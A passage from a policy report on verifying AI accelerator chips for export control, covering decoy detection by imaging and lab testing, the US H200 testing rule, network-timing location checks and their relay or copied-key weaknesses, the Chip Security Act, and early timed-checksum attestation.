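| IEEE | 7.35 × 5.75 mm | 2.5 µm | 12 minutes |
| IEEE | 1.47 × 1.15 mm | 0.5 µm | 30 minutes |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 1,200 cubic µm of a 130 nm chip | 75 to 80 nm | 10 hours |
| Fattaruso | Small piece of a modern chip | 4 nm | 40 hours |

At the rates in the IEEE slides, scanning an area the size of an H100's die would take about four hours at the coarser setting and ten days at the finer one. This kind of inspection can't image individual transistors. Fonseca and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, had to thin their chip to a few micrometers before imaging it, and the 4-nanometer image required a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building.

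A 30-second scan, which can show missing or misaligned bumps, is enough for a decoy check. It would reveal a plastic die or an empty package. It could also distinguish a real memory stack, with its layers and 20-micrometer bumps, from a plain block of silicon. The H100 has 80 GB of memory in five 16 GB stacks, so an H20 with 96 GB should have six stacks of the same size. If so, the sixth stack would reveal an H20 posing as an ordinary H100, but not one posing as an H200, which also has six.

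A chip normally survives a CT scan, but its owner may worry about damage. According to *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), engineers who investigated a faulty iPhone chip left CT until last, since the radiation leads them to classify it as destructive. CT scanners are laboratory machines, so the module usually has to travel to one. Huang's objection to sending chips away applies here, since someone can swap the chip on the way there or back. Inspectors would have to carry the module themselves and seal it when they put it back.

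### Opening a sample

Laboratories can determine a chip's class by taking it apart. The Canadian firm TechInsights removed a B200 from a Supermicro server for its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). It found two GPU dies and eight memory stacks, each with eight memory chips and a controller, and traced the stacks to the Korean manufacturer SK hynix. Laboratories can also examine the transistors with an electron microscope, but only by stripping away the layers above them.

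Destructive inspection ruins a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), an industry survey, warns that exposing the inside of a modern package can also smear its layers or remove the evidence of a fault. In the survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted improvement in non-destructive methods more than in destructive ones.

Opening one chip gives evidence about the others only if the holder could not predict which one would be opened. A holder who gets to choose will offer a broken chip and lose nothing. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) therefore proposes "cut and choose", in which the holder presents all the chips and the verifier picks some of them to destroy.

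### Genuine chips that no longer work

A dead H100 has the correct markings, capacitors, floor plan, memory stacks and bumps because it is an H100. It passes every test described here for identifying the kind of chip, including the destructive one unless the laboratory happens to find the fault. Failed H100s existed before the product went on sale, and Nvidia let ServeTheHome's reporter hold one in 2022, when he first handled an H100. Dead chips already turn up as decoys in the gaming market. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon sold a fake RTX 4090 FrankenGPU* describes a card sold as a 4090 that contained a burned-out 4080 processor.

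The supply of dead chips limits this trick. A smuggler needs one dead H100 to replace each working one, and would struggle to collect the thousands that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. A data center that wants to divert a few dozen GPUs might have enough failed ones of its own, especially if it reports them as working.

To expose a dead chip, an inspector has to make it compute. Testing a single card doesn't require a data center, and Gamers Nexus describes a smuggler who ran his GPU testing rig inside a Prius. For his own purpose, Huang recommends combining electrical tests, which show that a circuit works, with infrared imaging to rule out extra circuitry that could fake the result. On an accelerator, combining imaging with a working test can still be fooled. A dead H100 can sit in the socket for the X-ray while a heater draws its 700 watts and a relay fetches the answers from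 a working H100 abroad. To prevent this, the inspector has to disconnect the network or time the replies.

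## The laboratory tests required for H200 exports to China

Since January 15, 2026, the United States has considered each application to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China individually, provided that an independent American laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, introduced this policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It also applies to AMD's rival MI325X and anything less powerful. Previously, the department presumed that it would refuse a license to send such chips to China.

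Officials worry that an exporter licensed to ship H200s might send a stronger chip instead. This is the opposite of the decoy problem, in which a chip can do less than its label suggests.

### What the exporter declares and the laboratory checks

The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing power, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Willkie wrote in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) that these limits seemed designed to fit the H200 and the MI325X.

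An exporter must declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. It must also explain any change to the specifications since the model went on sale, which makes it harder to sell an improved chip under an old name. The laboratory must then confirm the declared figures, although the regulation doesn't list peak power among those the laboratory must be able to check.

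The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory cannot own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. But the exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays that fee, so a laboratory has a reason to be lenient to win more business. To discourage this, the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses the benefit of the new policy until it finds another laboratory.

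In its explanation of the rule, the bureau lets the laboratory test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory picks the sample, so the exporter can't simply set aside some real H200s for testing. But the bureau did not set a sample size, a test method or a tolerance for measurement error. The sample size the laboratory needs depends on how many wrong chips it wants to be sure of catching, and inspectors in a data center face the same problem.

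When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the testing would verify a chip's "performance and security". The regulation lists only performance figures, so a laboratory could comply without checking for hidden functions or firmware weaknesses.

### Working out the score

TPP measures how fast a chip can do the basic step of matrix multiplication, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The export rules define it as

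TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits).

The 2 is there because chip makers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Anyone can therefore work out the score from a data sheet by multiplying the speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score excludes speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

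Nvidia rates the H200 at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the chip's score as 15,832, which is 989.5 × 16. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the score is the same. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 20,900. The table applies the same calculation to the chips compared earlier.

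| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,000 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200's TPP is about 25 percent below the limit. The MI325X's is less than half a percent below it, so AMD could put the chip over the limit by raising its clock speed from 2,100 to 2,110 megahertz.

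TPP is based on the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which the definition assumes is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manuals or brochures. Laboratories can't measure this maximum directly, because real programs always run somewhat slower.

### What a timed run can show

A laboratory can still time a chip. Suppose it has the chip multiply two 30,000 × 30,000 matrices of random 16-bit numbers, which takes about 2 × 30,000³, or 54 trillion, operations. An H200 at its rated peak would finish in 55 milliseconds. If the chip takes 68 milliseconds, it performed 794 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,700.

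If the answer is correct and no other machine helped, the laboratory can conclude that the chip's true score is at least 12,700, because the chip cannot run faster than its hardware allows. The true score may be higher, since an H200 could take 68 milliseconds, but so could a B200 that someone had slowed down by lowering its power limit.

This makes a timed run a good test for decoys, because a correct answer that arrives fast enough shows that the chip can do at least as much as an H200. For an export ceiling, the verifier needs to know that the chip can do no more than the exporter declared. A timed run can't show this, because the exporter could deliberately slow down a faster chip. It would catch only a cheating exporter who didn't do so.

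The regulation requires laboratories to be able to confirm that a chip's four figures are "at or below" the declared ones. An H20 labeled as an H200 would meet this requirement, since none of its four figures is higher than the H200's. It should still fail, because the laboratory must also certify that the exporter's description is accurate. But nobody in a licensed sale has much reason to try this substitution, because the buyer would soon notice.

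Chip makers have hidden a chip's full speed before, for commercial reasons. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for gamers, but the next month it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on some of them. A laboratory that timed the card on Ethereum mining before then would have recorded about half the speed it could reach.

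An upper limit has to come from the hardware. The Hopper die in the H100 and H200 has 144 SMs, the repeated processing blocks, and Nvidia turns on 132 of them so that it can sell dies with a few faulty blocks. Each SM can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock tick. At the 1.83 billion ticks per second that Nvidia's rating assumes, 132 SMs can do 989 trillion operations per second. If someone turned on all 144 blocks and ran them at 1.98 billion ticks per second, the highest setting on an H100, the score would be about 18,700, which is above the declared 15,832 but still under 21,000.

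The same reasoning applies to memory. A B200 gets 8,000 gigabytes per second from eight stacks, or 1,000 from each. If the H200's six stacks were as fast, they would supply 6,000, below the ceiling of 6,500.

A laboratory that uses infrared and X-ray images to confirm that a chip has a Hopper die and six memory stacks can be fairly confident that it is under both ceilings, without running any speed tests. A B200 would be easy to tell apart because it has a second die. This argument relies on Nvidia's description of its own die. It also works less well for the MI325X, whose TPP is so close to the ceiling that a slightly higher clock speed would exceed it, and no image of the chip would show that.

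### How much two genuine chips differ

Any pass mark has to allow for speed differences between chips of the same model. Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured these differences at five large computing centers, including Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They tested more than 90 percent of the GPUs at these sites and collected over 18,800 hours of data. Performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent among GPUs of one model in one cluster. The worst were up to 1.5 times slower than the typical GPU.

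The differences begin in the factory, where small irregularities change how much current a die leaks and how fast its clock can run, according to *ClusterBench* (2026), a paper on testing whole clusters. Chips adjust their clocks to stay within power and heat limits, so a die that leaks more ends up slower. Cooling also matters, but *PAL* (2024), a follow-up by members of the same group, notes that temperature doesn't explain all of the variation and that slow GPUs stay slow. The size of the gap also depends on the program. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says the problem is getting worse as transistors shrink.

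Even a slow H200 should be easy to tell apart from a weaker substitute. Suppose a typical H200 reaches 80 percent of its rated speed, or about 790 trillion operations per second. One that is 1.5 times slower would reach about 530. An A100 cannot exceed 312, and an H20 cannot exceed 148. A pass mark of 400 would accept the slow H200 and reject both substitutes.

Speed tests can miss smaller differences between chips. The 16 percent gap between the H100 NVL and the standard H100 is within the range that Sinha and colleagues found among identical chips, so a single timing often couldn't tell the two apart. The half a percent between the MI325X and the ceiling is too small for any speed test to detect. An MI325X that ran 3 percent faster than a laboratory expected could just be a faster than average chip of that model.

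It is hard to tell from the published measurements how tight a laboratory's tolerance could be. Sinha and colleagues timed whole applications on GPUs that are now several generations old. *ClusterBench* notes that all the studies it reviewed also timed whole applications, and that nobody has yet studied the variation in tests of single components, such as raw arithmetic or memory speed. Exporters have to declare those component figures. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) is a small exception. It compared four A100s in the same machine and found that they took different amounts of time to change clock speed, but four chips are too few to set a tolerance, and the rule doesn't cover clock-speed changes.

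### Shipments under the rule

Neither the bureau nor Nvidia appears to have published a laboratory's name, the number of chips it tested or its method. Exporters must give the bureau the laboratory's name and address, so officials should know which laboratory they used. Nvidia has sold chips under the new policy, so if it followed the rule, a laboratory has tested some of them.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the bureau still presumes that it will refuse a license for chips sent to China from anywhere else. The chips therefore enter the United States before they reach the laboratory. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they incur a 25 percent tariff on entry.

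Nvidia received a license for a small number of H200s in February (Newsquawk, *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*). Late that month a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not sold any (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told another hearing that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

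ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

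These sales are hard to reconcile with a Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), in which two people said about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. In the quarter before the one with $2.4 billion in sales, H200 sales to Chinese customers were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue. The two quarters therefore total less than $3.3 billion, or at most about $5,500 for each of the 600,000 chips. The H200 sells for several times as much. An eight-GPU server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU, and three times that a year later.

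The 600,000 figure may be wrong, or Nvidia may have booked some of the revenue at another time. But if the figure is roughly right, many of the chips probably reached Hong Kong without a license, and no American laboratory would have tested those.

### After the chip leaves the laboratory

The laboratory's certificate covers only the chips tested in the United States on a particular day. The bureau did not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the boxes, so the certificate can't prove that the exported chips are the ones tested. An exporter could swap them on the way to the airport. Once the chips are abroad, the buyer can replace them, sell them or change their settings without invalidating the certificate.

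The bureau relies on paperwork for what happens after export. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, list any remote users in China and several other countries, and certify that no military user will have access. The bureau promises to check these statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Prosecutors allege that false documents of this general kind helped the Supermicro defendants get servers past the company's compliance staff.

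Some buyers already look doubtful. Tom's Hardware reported in *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* that the two companies have empty offices or unknown addresses, and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, reported that procurement records show a university with close ties to military research had obtained H200s. Those chips may not have come through a licensed sale. Even if they had, a perfect laboratory test would have confirmed the declared total processing performance of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

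The bureau could make more use of the laboratory visit by having technicians record each chip's fingerprint and the certificate for its secret key. Any method of recognizing an individual chip later needs a first measurement from a time when everyone agrees the chip is genuine, and for these exports that time is the day in the laboratory. Technicians would have to record every chip, since records of a sample would identify only the sample. An inspector in China could then check whether a given H200 was one of the licensed ones, although American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make such visits.

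## Checking a chip's location by response time, and the decoy that answers for it

Inspections abroad are also slow. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security currently has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a check that needs no visit. An ordinary server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

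GPS would locate a chip more precisely than response time, but satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and they are easy to fake. Researchers at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Another team built a working attack for about $200.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. IAPS therefore writes the greatest possible distance as D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. A landmark measures the round trip, so the more practical form is

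greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms.

A reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the message was sent comes from at most 500 kilometers away. This holds even if the message and the reply take different routes, because each must cover at least the straight-line distance.

The number has to be new each time, or the holder could collect signed answers in advance and store them next to the landmark. The landmark should also do the timing itself. In the simplest version that IAPS describes, the chip sends a message containing the current time, so a holder could make the journey look shorter by setting the chip's clock slightly ahead.

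Using several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position. Suppose landmarks A and B are 600 kilometers apart on a west-east line, and C is 400 kilometers north of the midpoint between them. A chip answers A and B in 4 milliseconds each and C in 2.5, so it must be within 400 kilometers of A, 400 of B and 250 of C. The circles around A and B overlap in a lens about 200 kilometers wide and 530 long. Adding the circle around C leaves only the northern tip of the lens, a patch about 115 kilometers from north to south and 130 across.

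Suppose the holder delays every answer by 1 millisecond. The three limits grow to 500, 500 and 350 kilometers, and the patch grows to about 350 by 380 kilometers. The chip's true position is still inside the patch, because extra delay only makes the circles larger. Delay can make the chip's position less certain, but it cannot make the chip appear nearer than it is.

A timely reply therefore proves that whatever signed it is nearby. A late reply doesn't show where the signer is, because the delay may come from distance, a busy network or a roundabout route. IAPS notes that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

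Many older methods for locating computers ignore this asymmetry. They estimate the most likely position and treat a long delay as a sign of distance, so the holder can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. A 2010 experiment that IAPS cites moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A verifier can avoid this problem by using response time only to set an upper limit on distance, and by treating any chip that misses the deadline as unverified.

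### How tight the deadline can be

Export officials mainly need to know that a chip is not in China, which is easier than finding its exact location. The deadline for a response therefore depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest point in China. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and the resulting round-trip times.

| Landmark | Nearest point in mainland China or Hainan | Deadline at fiber speed | Deadline at vacuum speed |
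|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km (Hainan) | 19.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Osaka | 960 km (Jilin province) | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Taipei | 180 km (Fujian province) | 1.8 ms | 1.2 ms |

IAPS works through the Osaka case with real network measurements. The one-way time from a data center in Tokyo is 4.665 milliseconds, so a chip with that response time must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which rules out China. From Shanghai the time is 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the limit at 4,848 kilometers. That gives officials a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the chip is in China.

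The honest chip in Tokyo passes narrowly, with a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds against a deadline of 9.6, so slight congestion would make it fail. It would also fail the stricter vacuum-speed deadline. A chip too far away could never meet that deadline, but IAPS found in trials with real network times that it would often reject honest chips, perhaps more than half the time. A distant chip could in principle meet the fiber-speed deadline, because radio and laser links through air or space are about 50 percent faster than fiber. In 9.6 milliseconds, a perfect radio link could make a round trip to a point 1,440 kilometers away, and Shanghai is about 1,370 kilometers from Osaka. IAPS doubts that anyone could switch between fiber and radio quickly enough to exploit this. A landmark in Tokyo would prevent it and give the honest chip a much wider margin.

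An unsigned follow-up with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests measuring each round trip about 20 times and keeping the fastest. This reduces false alarms, since congestion can only add delay. Repeating a fingerprint test gives an impostor more chances to pass, but repeating this test doesn't help a chip that is too far away, because no signal can travel faster than light.

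The follow-up also proposes that landmarks measure the delays between one another to work out how distance usually relates to delay in that region. Such methods have located computers to within about 100 kilometers, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. This approach is riskier because the distance limit then depends on normal internet delays, and a holder can use a faster connection. For example, Tokyo is about 400 kilometers from Osaka, and the round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, or 43 kilometers per millisecond. At that pace, a 20-millisecond reply would mean the chip is at most 860 kilometers away, but on a straight private fiber it could be 2,000 kilometers away.

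Private fiber of this kind can be rented. IAPS estimates that "dark fiber", unused strands in existing cables, costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At that price, a line from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. It would defeat a limit based on ordinary traffic, but not the plain rule of 100 kilometers per millisecond, which already assumes a perfectly straight fiber.

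Another attack targets the landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a third of them moved the apparent location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks inside China would be the most exposed, but a test that only has to show that chips are outside China doesn't need any there.

### The relay and the clock

As long as the secret key stays inside the chip, a decoy has to work as a relay and fetch each signature from the real chip. The detour costs the holder 1 millisecond for every 100 kilometers between the decoy and the chip. The distance a relay can hide is therefore

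hidden distance in km = 100 × slack in ms,

where the slack is the deadline minus the time an honest chip needs to receive the number, sign it and reply.

Suppose officials want to check that a chip is in a particular data center, 30 kilometers from the landmark. The signal's round trip takes 0.3 milliseconds, and suppose signing takes another 0.5. If officials set a deadline of 3 milliseconds to allow for roundabout routing, 2.2 milliseconds are left over. A decoy in the data center could use that time to relay the challenge to the real chip up to 220 kilometers away over straight fiber, or 330 kilometers away by radio. If officials raised the deadline to 10 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, the real chip could be 920 kilometers away by fiber. The distance would be much shorter for a smuggler using the ordinary internet.

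Checking whether a chip is in China is easier, because the deadline for that check already allows for any route. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, with or without a relay, and misses the 19.7-millisecond deadline.

Even an honest system includes a small relay, because GPUs aren't built to communicate over the internet and the server's main processor handles the exchange. The follow-up says this processor should pass on only messages that the GPU has signed. But the main processor can be in Malaysia while the GPU is somewhere else, and the landmark can detect this only from the response time.

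The follow-up recommends secondary checks for suspicious readings, such as tracing the network route and looking up the internet address in databases. These would catch a smuggler who simply plugged in the chip in another country, but a relay would pass them because its address and the route to it are real. Proxies can only add delay, as the follow-up says, but that protects the verifier only if the deadline leaves little slack.

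### When the key leaves the chip

If someone copies the secret key out of the chip, no deadline helps, because a small computer at the approved site can sign each number itself, perhaps faster than the GPU would have. The landmark receives a valid signature on time, and officials record the chip as present. The real chip can run in China as long as it never contacts a landmark. More landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely.

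IAPS says its scheme depends on the chip keeping its key secret, and leaves the details to future work. GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, calls the key "unextractable" in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Tee and Happel disagree, and would replace keys with fingerprints. A timed checksum, a calculation that only the right chip can finish fast enough, also avoids depending on a key.

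The assumption looks weaker than it did when Brass and Aarne wrote. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a probe between a server's main processor and its memory modules. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors and used them to undermine the protection that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode gives to AI workloads. They did not extract a key from a GPU, and the probe can't be attached to an H100's memory, which is sealed in the package. But one of the location schemes that IAPS cites runs its software in a protected area of an Intel processor at both ends, so a stolen Intel key could let someone impersonate either side.

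Nvidia does not intend this mode to resist advanced physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs from a well-run cloud company, but a smuggler can keep the chip on a workbench for as long as necessary. Attackers must still break into each GPU separately, which protects the scheme, but a firmware flaw that exposed keys without anyone opening the package would remove that protection for thousands of chips at once.

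### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the idea with H100s, using servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the task, as landmarks. The demonstration suggests that the H100's existing key is sufficient and that no new network of servers is needed. Google sends much of its traffic over its own private network, which the follow-up advises against because it can add delay. The added delay would cause false alarms but would not help a smuggler. The demonstration tested honest chips, but against a decoy the same setup would depend on its deadline and on the secrecy of the key.

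In 2024 IAPS estimated that the scheme would need several dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $2.5 billion Company-1 spent on servers.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge. *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (Converge Digest, 2026) describes it as a service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it against smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company now describes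 it as a way to verify the location and identity of its products. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence would probably catch most of the simpler decoys. An empty case sends no data, and an H20 with altered software could not produce the cryptographic identity of a particular H100. A relay would pass if the tool infers location from the customer's internet address. If the tool uses timed replies, the result depends on the slack, as it does for any landmark. A copied key would pass with either method.

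Limited coverage is a more immediate problem. Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The new requirement will raise the number, but it applies only to foreign neoclouds, so it would miss a front company that said it wanted the GPUs for its own use or that had an American address. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it profits from the sales it would be checking. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends avoiding this by having a government-certified outside organization run the landmarks.

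### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The original Senate version required "chip security mechanisms" for the most powerful AI chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these mechanisms could include regular check-ins with a server.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the original. The department would have to do so only as far as is "practicable" with techniques feasible at the time. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to.

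In July supporters moved to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November negotiators were still working on the final text, which they expected to release in December.

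One clause in the House committee's text suits a timing check well. It would require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to recheck or repair it. Under a ping scheme, that would cover missing and late replies, so a smuggler could not avoid a report simply by unplugging the chip. The clause also covers attempts to spoof or manipulate the mechanism, but a company can report only what it notices, and a decoy with a copied key does not cause the check to fail.

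Whether the Act would expose simpler decoys depends on which mechanism the department chooses. If it accepts on-site audits alone, holders could show auditors replicas, as prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. A ping would have been a harder test, since none of the 2,107 replicas in the warehouse could have answered. Genuine new servers still in their boxes can't answer either, so the rule would need a date by which each chip must first reply. Until then, a buyer could say that the machines were waiting for a data center. The follow-up suggests having owners report resales and retirements to explain why a chip has stopped replying.

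### Objections from the industry, and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says its staff responded to the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 demonstration supports Foster on feasibility, at least when the chip's owner cooperates.

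Some critics have said that the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied in Transformer that the necessary key is already in the processors, so a firmware update should be enough. According to one IAPS estimate, the work could take as little as six months.

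Nvidia seems to worry mainly about losing sales. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, and foreign customers who suspect American surveillance could turn to rivals such as Huawei. Nvidia has promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A timing check doesn't require any of the three. It shows that a certain key signed a number and how long that took, without sending the landmark any of the customer's data.

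Supporters also point to the text of the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" such features. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a company could still add one voluntarily. The clause does mean that a failed ping would lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, and would not switch the chip off.

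Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so a ping can't reach them. CAIS Action Fund answers that the bill allows on-site audits of these data centers. That is a fair answer for owners with secrets to protect, but a smuggler can claim to be such an owner and would then face only the periodic audits that Rehman criticizes.

In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer argues that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on American companies while doing little to stop capable adversaries. Hoefer would prefer better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. Hoefer is largely right about capable adversaries, since a state that can copy keys can defeat the check. IAPS concedes this and compares its scheme to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled attackers get past it.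 The scheme would probably catch the alleged smugglers described so far, who mostly relied on false paperwork.

CSET judges ping checks the most robust and feasible method when physical inspections back them up, but warns that their shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. It expects the pings to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. An inspector following up a lead can also catch decoys that a ping can't, because a relay or a computer with a copied key has to sit where the GPU server should be, and opening the case would expose it.

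## SAGE, a timed checksum run on an A100

A computer with a copied key passes any check that relies on the key. A verifier can avoid this by asking for a result that only the right hardware can produce in time. This method is called software-based attestation, although the machine signs nothing. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the machine must run a particular program on it and return the right answer before a deadline.

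### Timing ordinary computers

Kennell and Jamieson (2003), in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, proposed a test to let a server recognize a real desktop computer running the right software. The test program read bytes from the computer's memory in a scrambled order and added them to a running total, called a checksum. It also mixed in side effects of running on the processor, such as how often it had to look up a memory address again. A real processor produces these side effects automatically, but a program that simulates the processor has to calculate each one.

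A 133 MHz Pentium finished the test in 7.93 seconds. Kennell and Jamieson then used advance knowledge of the test to write a simulator, and ran it on a processor with a clock 18 times as fast. The simulator took 10.72 seconds, which they set as the deadline. They accepted that as computers got faster, the test would stop working for slow processors like the Pentium.

Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, beat the test by changing the program on a genuine processor rather than simulating one. Kennell and Jamieson had declined to share their code, so the Berkeley team rebuilt it from the published description. The checksum program filled only about half of its page of memory, and the team hid their own code in the empty half. Whenever the checksum read that half, the hidden code supplied the zero that should have been there. The side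 effects came out right or were easy to correct. The altered program took 35 percent longer, about as much as the deadline allowed.

They also noted that none of the side effects measured time, so a cheater could claim to have a 2-gigahertz processor and use a 3-gigahertz one. A cheater could also easily relay the test to a real Pentium, which would have had 2.79 seconds to spare, enough for a signal to travel to any place on Earth and back. The team imagined a business that answered such tests for video-game cheaters at $2 a month. Kennell (2008), in *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems*, later cited the software method's deficiencies as a reason to develop a hardware version.

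*Pioneer*, published in 2005 by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, dropped most of the side effects and relied on speed. Its program computed a checksum over its own instructions and was written so tightly that any extra instruction should slow it down. A correct answer on time therefore meant that the program was intact, and it could then check other software on the same machine. The scheme depended on nobody finding a faster way to compute the checksum, which the team could not prove. It also assumed that nobody had replaced the processor with a faster one or overclocked it (run it above its rated clock speed), and that the machine got no help from another computer. To prevent such help, the team suggested connecting the machine to the verifier by a cable.

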